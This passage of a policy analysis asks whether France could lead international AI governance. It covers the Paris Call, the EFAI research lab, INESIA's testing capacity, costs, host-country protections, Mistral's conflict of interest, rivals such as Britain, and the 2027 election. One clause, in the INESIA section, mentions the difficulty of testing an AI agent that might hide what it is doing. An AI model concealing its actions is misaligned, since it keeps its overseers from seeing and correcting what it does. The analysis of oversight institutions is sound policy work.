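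If governments act without the United States and China, a club for testing and incident reporting is a much safer choice than a limit on training. If the major powers later agree on something better, the club will have wasted some money but can hand over its methods. A limit on training would hold back Mistral and Cohere while leaving every company ahead of them free to continue.

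## What leading would require of France

In September Macron called for an international AI organisation. By early December France had published no mandate or budget for one and had not offered to host it. Diplomats often prepare such proposals in private, so Macron may not have dropped the idea. But someone has to decide what the organisation will do, write its mandate, find founding members, pay for a secretariat, give it a headquarters with legal protection and lend it staff who can test AI models. The work would also have to continue after Macron leaves office in May 2027.

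France can do most of this when it wants to. It joined six other countries in launching the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory, at the Tech Creators Summit in Paris on 2 December. The table compares the plan in the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) with what France has made public about Macron's organisation. The opening date comes from Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

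| Task | Macron's organisation | EFAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the jobs | Two aims, keeping control of AI and preventing its concentration, but no functions | Open research beyond large language models |
| Draft a mandate | Nothing published | An outline |
| Gather founding members | None named | Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with the European Commission |
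| Pay for it | Nothing announced | More than €1 billion to start; companies have promised €800 million over five years |
| Provide a seat and legal status | No offer | An EU consortium, with fast-tracked approval |
| Supply technical resources | None pledged | 100 million hours of chip time a year for five years |
| Outlast one government | Nothing binding | Five-year pledges; opening due in the second quarter of 2027 |

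EFAI was easier to set up than Macron's organisation because EU countries already have a legal form for joint digital projects and nobody has to let inspectors into a data centre. Even so, France could have written a two-page mandate for Macron's organisation without a treaty or an agreement with Washington, and ten weeks after the speech it had not published one.

### Choosing the jobs

The other requirements depend on what kind of organisation France proposes. One with inspectors would need a treaty and American consent, while another scientific panel would duplicate the UN's.

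The Paris Call created two jobs that nobody has yet taken on: running its repository of tests and receiving warnings about serious incidents. France could offer to do both for the nine states and the companies that signed. Its mandate would have to define a serious incident, set a deadline for passing on a warning, and specify who may read the details.

France would then have to decide whom to invite, which Macron has left unclear. A warning service could start with the democracies and add China later, but France would need to tell China about that plan at the outset. Otherwise China would have good reason to see the service as another group formed against it.

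### What it would cost

The British figures in this table come from the country's technology department, DSIT, and the others are approximate.

| Body | Main job | Yearly budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC and its secretariat, Geneva | Organising reviews of climate science | Usually under 10 million Swiss francs | About a dozen in the secretariat |
| International Bureau of Weights and Measures, near Paris | Keeping countries' measurements comparable | About €13 million | About 70 |
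| AI Security Institute, Britain | Testing frontier models | £66 million in 2025–26, then £60 million a year planned to 2029–30 | Over 100 technical staff |
| IAEA, Vienna | Nuclear inspections, safety and technical help | Over €400 million, before voluntary contributions | About 2,500 |
| INESIA, France | Testing AI and studying its risks | No separate figure published | No figure published |

The IPCC costs little to run because it does not pay its authors. A secretariat that received incident reports and ran a repository would need its own staff around the clock, but a budget like that of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures would probably be enough. France could pay that without contributions from other countries.

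A testing institute like the British one costs about €70 million a year. In 2024, France's AI commission proposed spending almost as much, €60 million a year, on its whole diplomatic initiative. Inspectors would cost more. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million, over a third of its regular budget, on verification. If the 26 countries that had joined the Call for Control by late September split that sum equally, each would pay about €6 million. The cost might be two or three times higher because AI specialists earn more than most nuclear inspectors. Even then, raising the money would be much easier than getting permission for inspectors to enter.

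France's partners may doubt that it will spend what it promises. The Cour des comptes (2025), which audits French public spending, found that the state had budgeted €1.1 billion for its AI strategy in 2023–2025, a third less than it had announced. By mid-2025 it had used only 35% of that money. According to the full report, published by Vie publique, the government also launched this phase without a prior evaluation and then changed its priorities, budget and timetable considerably. An international secretariat would struggle to hire staff with such unreliable funding. France could reassure its partners by paying for the first two or three years in advance.

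### What INESIA can contribute

France is far behind the United States and China in building models and is trying to gain influence over AI safety by promoting INESIA, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). INESIA held a scientific day on 7 December. *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*, from the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes research on cyberattacks, AI agents, dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, and models' positions on narratives in public debate. Three of INESIA's four member organisations also published a technical report on evaluating AI in cybersecurity.

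INESIA's plans for 2027 would suit an international role. It plans to improve evaluation methods, build French expertise in adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), follow up on the diagnosis of incidents, and work more closely with the international testing network.

Its capacity is harder to judge. LaLIST's *Billet : Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) reports that Inria, one of INESIA's members, launched a €13.5 million research programme on AI evaluation and safety in September. Britain's institute will spend that much in about ten weeks. Another member, the national testing laboratory LNE (2025), has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, mostly for language, images and robotics. This has given it experience in measurement, but testing a translation program is little help in working out how to test an agent that might hide what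 it is doing.

Staff are scarce too. The French Sénat reports that the 2026 budget gave 18 new posts to the defence and security secretariat that helps steer INESIA. The secretariat has many other duties, so INESIA can have received only some of these posts. La Lettre's *Cyber : le compte-gouttes des créations de postes* (2026) reports that the government is struggling to reinforce its cybersecurity services after a series of serious intrusions this year. The specialists who could test models for an international body are therefore also the people France needs to protect its own networks. In August ANSSI, which was receiving many requests to assess AI systems, sought an outside contractor to check its approach to future evaluations (La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026)). This was sensible, but it suggests that ANSSI had not yet settled its method.

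Britain's institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to DSIT. France does not appear to have comparable agreements. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that Britain promised its institute another £120 million in October. France cannot catch up by spring, so it would do better to ask Britain to do much of the technical work. Germany could also help. It is creating an AI security institute inspired by the British one and has issued joint statements with Britain and France about it, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

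### A seat in Paris

An organisation that holds companies' secrets needs legal protection from its host country as well as security against theft. In a headquarters agreement, the host usually promises that its police will not enter the premises without permission, that its courts will not seize files or try staff for their official work, and that delegates from every member state can get visas. OpenAI would be reluctant to share test results on an unreleased model if a French court could order the secretariat to hand them over, or if it suspected that the results might reach its French competitor Mistral.

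Paris has long hosted international organisations, including the OECD and UNESCO. An office inside the OECD could open quickly because the legal protection already exists, and the Financial Action Task Force already has its secretariat there. But neither the OECD nor UNESCO would be an obvious home for an organisation meant to include both China and the United States. China belongs to UNESCO but not to the OECD, and the United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

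France also has two better precedents. One is the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which has worked just outside Paris under a treaty since 1875 and counts both the United States and China as members. It helps national laboratories show that a kilogram measured in Beijing equals one measured in Washington, and it has no power to punish anyone. AI testers need a similar way to show that their results are comparable. INESIA already has a link to this field through LNE, which coordinates France's work on measurement standards.

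The other precedent is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France whose members are China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They signed the treaty at the Élysée in November 2006, after a long contest between France and Japan over the site. Japan gave way in return for a larger share of the contracts and staff, and the right to propose the first director. The EU pays nearly half the construction cost. ITER is many years late, but it shows that France can host Americans, Chinese and Russians in one organisation. However, the members joined to obtain a technology, and it would be harder to get them to agree on limits on AI.

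### Diplomatic and nuclear experience

As a permanent member of the Security Council, France can raise AI there at any time and would have a vote on any sanctions. But not everyone sees France as a neutral host. It has a veto and nuclear weapons, which puts it among the privileged few that poorer countries complain about when they discuss the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

France is also about to lose two positions that let it schedule meetings between governments. The United States takes over the G7 presidency on 1 January 2027, and France will not preside over the Security Council again until around the end of that year. Without these positions, France will have to persuade governments to attend the meetings it proposes.

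France's experience with nuclear inspections is more relevant to leading AI governance than its reactors are. French officials know how to admit inspectors to civilian plants while protecting military secrets, and an AI agency would face the same problem at any data centre that does some military work. A French laboratory also analyses samples for the IAEA. France's record also shows how long a major power can stay outside an international agreement. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature.

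Cheap nuclear electricity attracts data centres, and France could regulate those on its soil. Energy Connects' *Macron's G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026) reports that the Japanese investor SoftBank has agreed to invest up to €75 billion in French projects. If the company builds all three planned sites in northern France, they will need nearly twice the output of the country's most modern nuclear plant. But such plans can fall through, as when the cloud company Fluidstack abandoned a €10 billion French project it had promised last year. The French data centres that do open will probably depend on American chips and cloud services, which Washington can restrict.

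### Does Mistral help or hurt?

In November 2023, as the EU was finalising its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. They proposed codes of conduct for developers instead, with no penalties at first. France wanted to protect Mistral, which was then less than a year old. Cédric O, a former digital minister who had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder, argued publicly for lighter rules. After negotiators agreed on binding rules, Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer invented.

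France accepted the Act in February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed people who had defended Mistral as Europe's alternative to the American giants. If France had won the argument, the European Commission might now be unable to fine developers of frontier models.

A stake in the industry could still make France more credible. Norway would give up very little by agreeing to strict tests for frontier models, because it has no company that builds them, whereas a French company would have to pass any test France accepted. Officials who deal with a developer every week also learn which rules are practical. In the ozone negotiations, US support for limits counted for more because the country was home to DuPont, the largest producer of the ozone-depleting chemicals. France also has a strong research base, and rose from 13th to fifth in one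 global AI index, according to the Cour des comptes.

It is just as easy to argue that France has a conflict of interest. Energy Connects reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, often visits the Élysée and that Macron has encouraged large French companies to work with the firm. A government this close to one developer might weaken the rules for everyone, as France tried to do in 2023. Or it might support limits set just above the size of Mistral's models, so that Mistral could catch up while its American rivals waited. Because Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, France also has a commercial reason to resist controls on open release, even when there are good safety reasons for them.

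OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has praised Macron for the 2025 Paris summit, saying it changed the conversation in Europe. Praise like this helps France get companies to sign its declarations, but other governments will wonder how hard France would press those companies later.

On the evidence so far, the conflict of interest looks more serious. France fought to spare Mistral from binding rules, and Mistral has had to do almost nothing as a result of signing the Paris Call. France could change this fairly easily. It could ask Mistral to let INESIA and a foreign institute test its next large model before release, and to publish any findings that were safe to disclose. A bad result would delay a French product, and France could point to that when it asked OpenAI to accept the same testing and disclosure.

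### The "European preference"

Four days after the Paris Call, Macron called for a "European preference" in AI. Xinhua's *La France et les Pays-Bas organiseront une réunion sur l'indépendance européenne* (2026) quotes him as saying that a European company with a leading model should find its computing power, capital and customers in Europe. He mentioned Mistral and wanted European companies to get their first big contracts in Europe. France and the Netherlands then organised the 2 December meeting in Paris.

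Besides EFAI, that meeting produced a second declaration with a confusingly similar name, the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026). Eight European groups also joined forces to "win the AI race", in the words of Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026). By early December, France was asking Europeans to compete in that race, after gathering developers in November to discuss the dangers of frontier AI.

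A government can favour European AI suppliers and also want AI to be safe, since the EU could enforce its safety rules more easily on European models. But if France favours suppliers because they are European, it weakens the case for a rule that governments buy only independently tested AI, because Washington can more easily call that rule discriminatory. The companies that lost contracts would include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose promises are the most valuable part of the Paris Call.

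EFAI will not soon free Europe from this dependence. Its 100 million hours of chip time a year equal about 11,400 chips running continuously. A training run of 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, slightly above California's threshold, would take about 84 million hours on chips like Nvidia's H100. EFAI could manage roughly one such run a year if it did nothing else, and the leading companies are already well past that scale. The laboratory intends to look for new methods instead, which is a reasonable bet for a latecomer. If it succeeds, France will have another frontier developer to regulate, one that it helped to create.

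### Other governments that could lead

Britain is France's strongest rival. Andy Burnham wants common AI standards from the G20 in 2027, which would give governments the transparency and access they need to prepare for risks, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). He presents Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026).

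On 30 November UK Prime Minister Burnham added that, under his proposed "Manchester Compact", people would be able to intervene in what advanced AI does, companies would report incidents, and independent experts would check safety (EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). The UK government will publish its full G20 priorities after the Miami summit in December (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

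This overlaps so much with the Paris Call that two separate efforts would waste time. Britain has the better testing institute and a year in charge of a group that includes both the United States and China. France has a text that companies have already signed. The two governments get on well enough to combine their efforts. Burnham joined Macron's call on 9 November and thanked him for advancing cooperation (Prime Minister's Office, *PM call with President Macron of France*, 2026). France might have to let the final agreement be named after Manchester, which could be difficult for a president concerned with his legacy.

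Norway and Finland lead the larger group of states, and their text already mentions a possible institution. Neither has a frontier developer to protect, so they can ask for inspections without anyone suspecting an industrial motive. But they lack France's embassies and international headquarters. It would be natural for the Nordic countries to draft the mandate and for Paris to offer the building. Finland signed both Calls and is a founding member of EFAI, so it would be a good partner to ask first.

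Canada, which founded the Global Partnership on AI with France, is home to Yoshua Bengio and has a prime minister who has run an international board. But it also has a commercial AI developer, Cohere, which has bought the German company Aleph Alpha, so Canada faces much the same conflict of interest as France.

The European Commission can demand information from developers and fine them, which none of these governments can do. INESIA already supports the application of the AI Act, and France could also lend the Commission testers. The Commission would get the credit for their work, so France might have to choose between leading visibly and helping the institution that has these powers.

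### The election of 2027

French law prevents Macron from standing for a third consecutive term, and the presidential election is due in the spring. By June no clear successor had emerged in his camp. Sylvain Bersinger, an economics consultant quoted by Energy Connects, expects many of the likely winners to say they reject his legacy.

The known positions on an international AI organisation are closer than they may seem. Olivier Faure wants yearly meetings of leaders, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon supports a world authority, according to Noovo Info. Mélenchon also wants the "decolonization of technology" from American influence. He would find it hard to pursue both goals, since a world authority would need access to American companies.

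The right-wing National Rally could matter most, because polls in June suggested that it would probably reach the second round. It has backed simpler permits and faster construction for data centres. Bersinger describes it as wavering between protectionism and support for technology. It has long opposed giving French powers to the EU, so it seems unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors. It might accept a small secretariat in Paris, which would bring prestige but have no authority over the French government.

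Macron has about five months left in office, which rules out a treaty. The French constitution requires parliament to approve treaties on international organisations, and Macron lost his majority in the lower house in 2024. Legislation on related subjects has moved slowly since then. Loupia (2026) reports in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* that Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI on 14 October. By that date, the lower house had still not debated, in full session, a cybersecurity law that the EU had wanted almost two years earlier.

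By May, France could set up something smaller, with a published mandate, a few founding members, an office funded for two or three years, and a dozen testers on loan. Appointing a director from another country and sharing the cost with a second government would help, since a new president could cancel a French project more easily than one that Finland or Canada was also paying for. ITER has outlasted three French presidents, partly because the six other members would have objected if any president had tried to pull France out.
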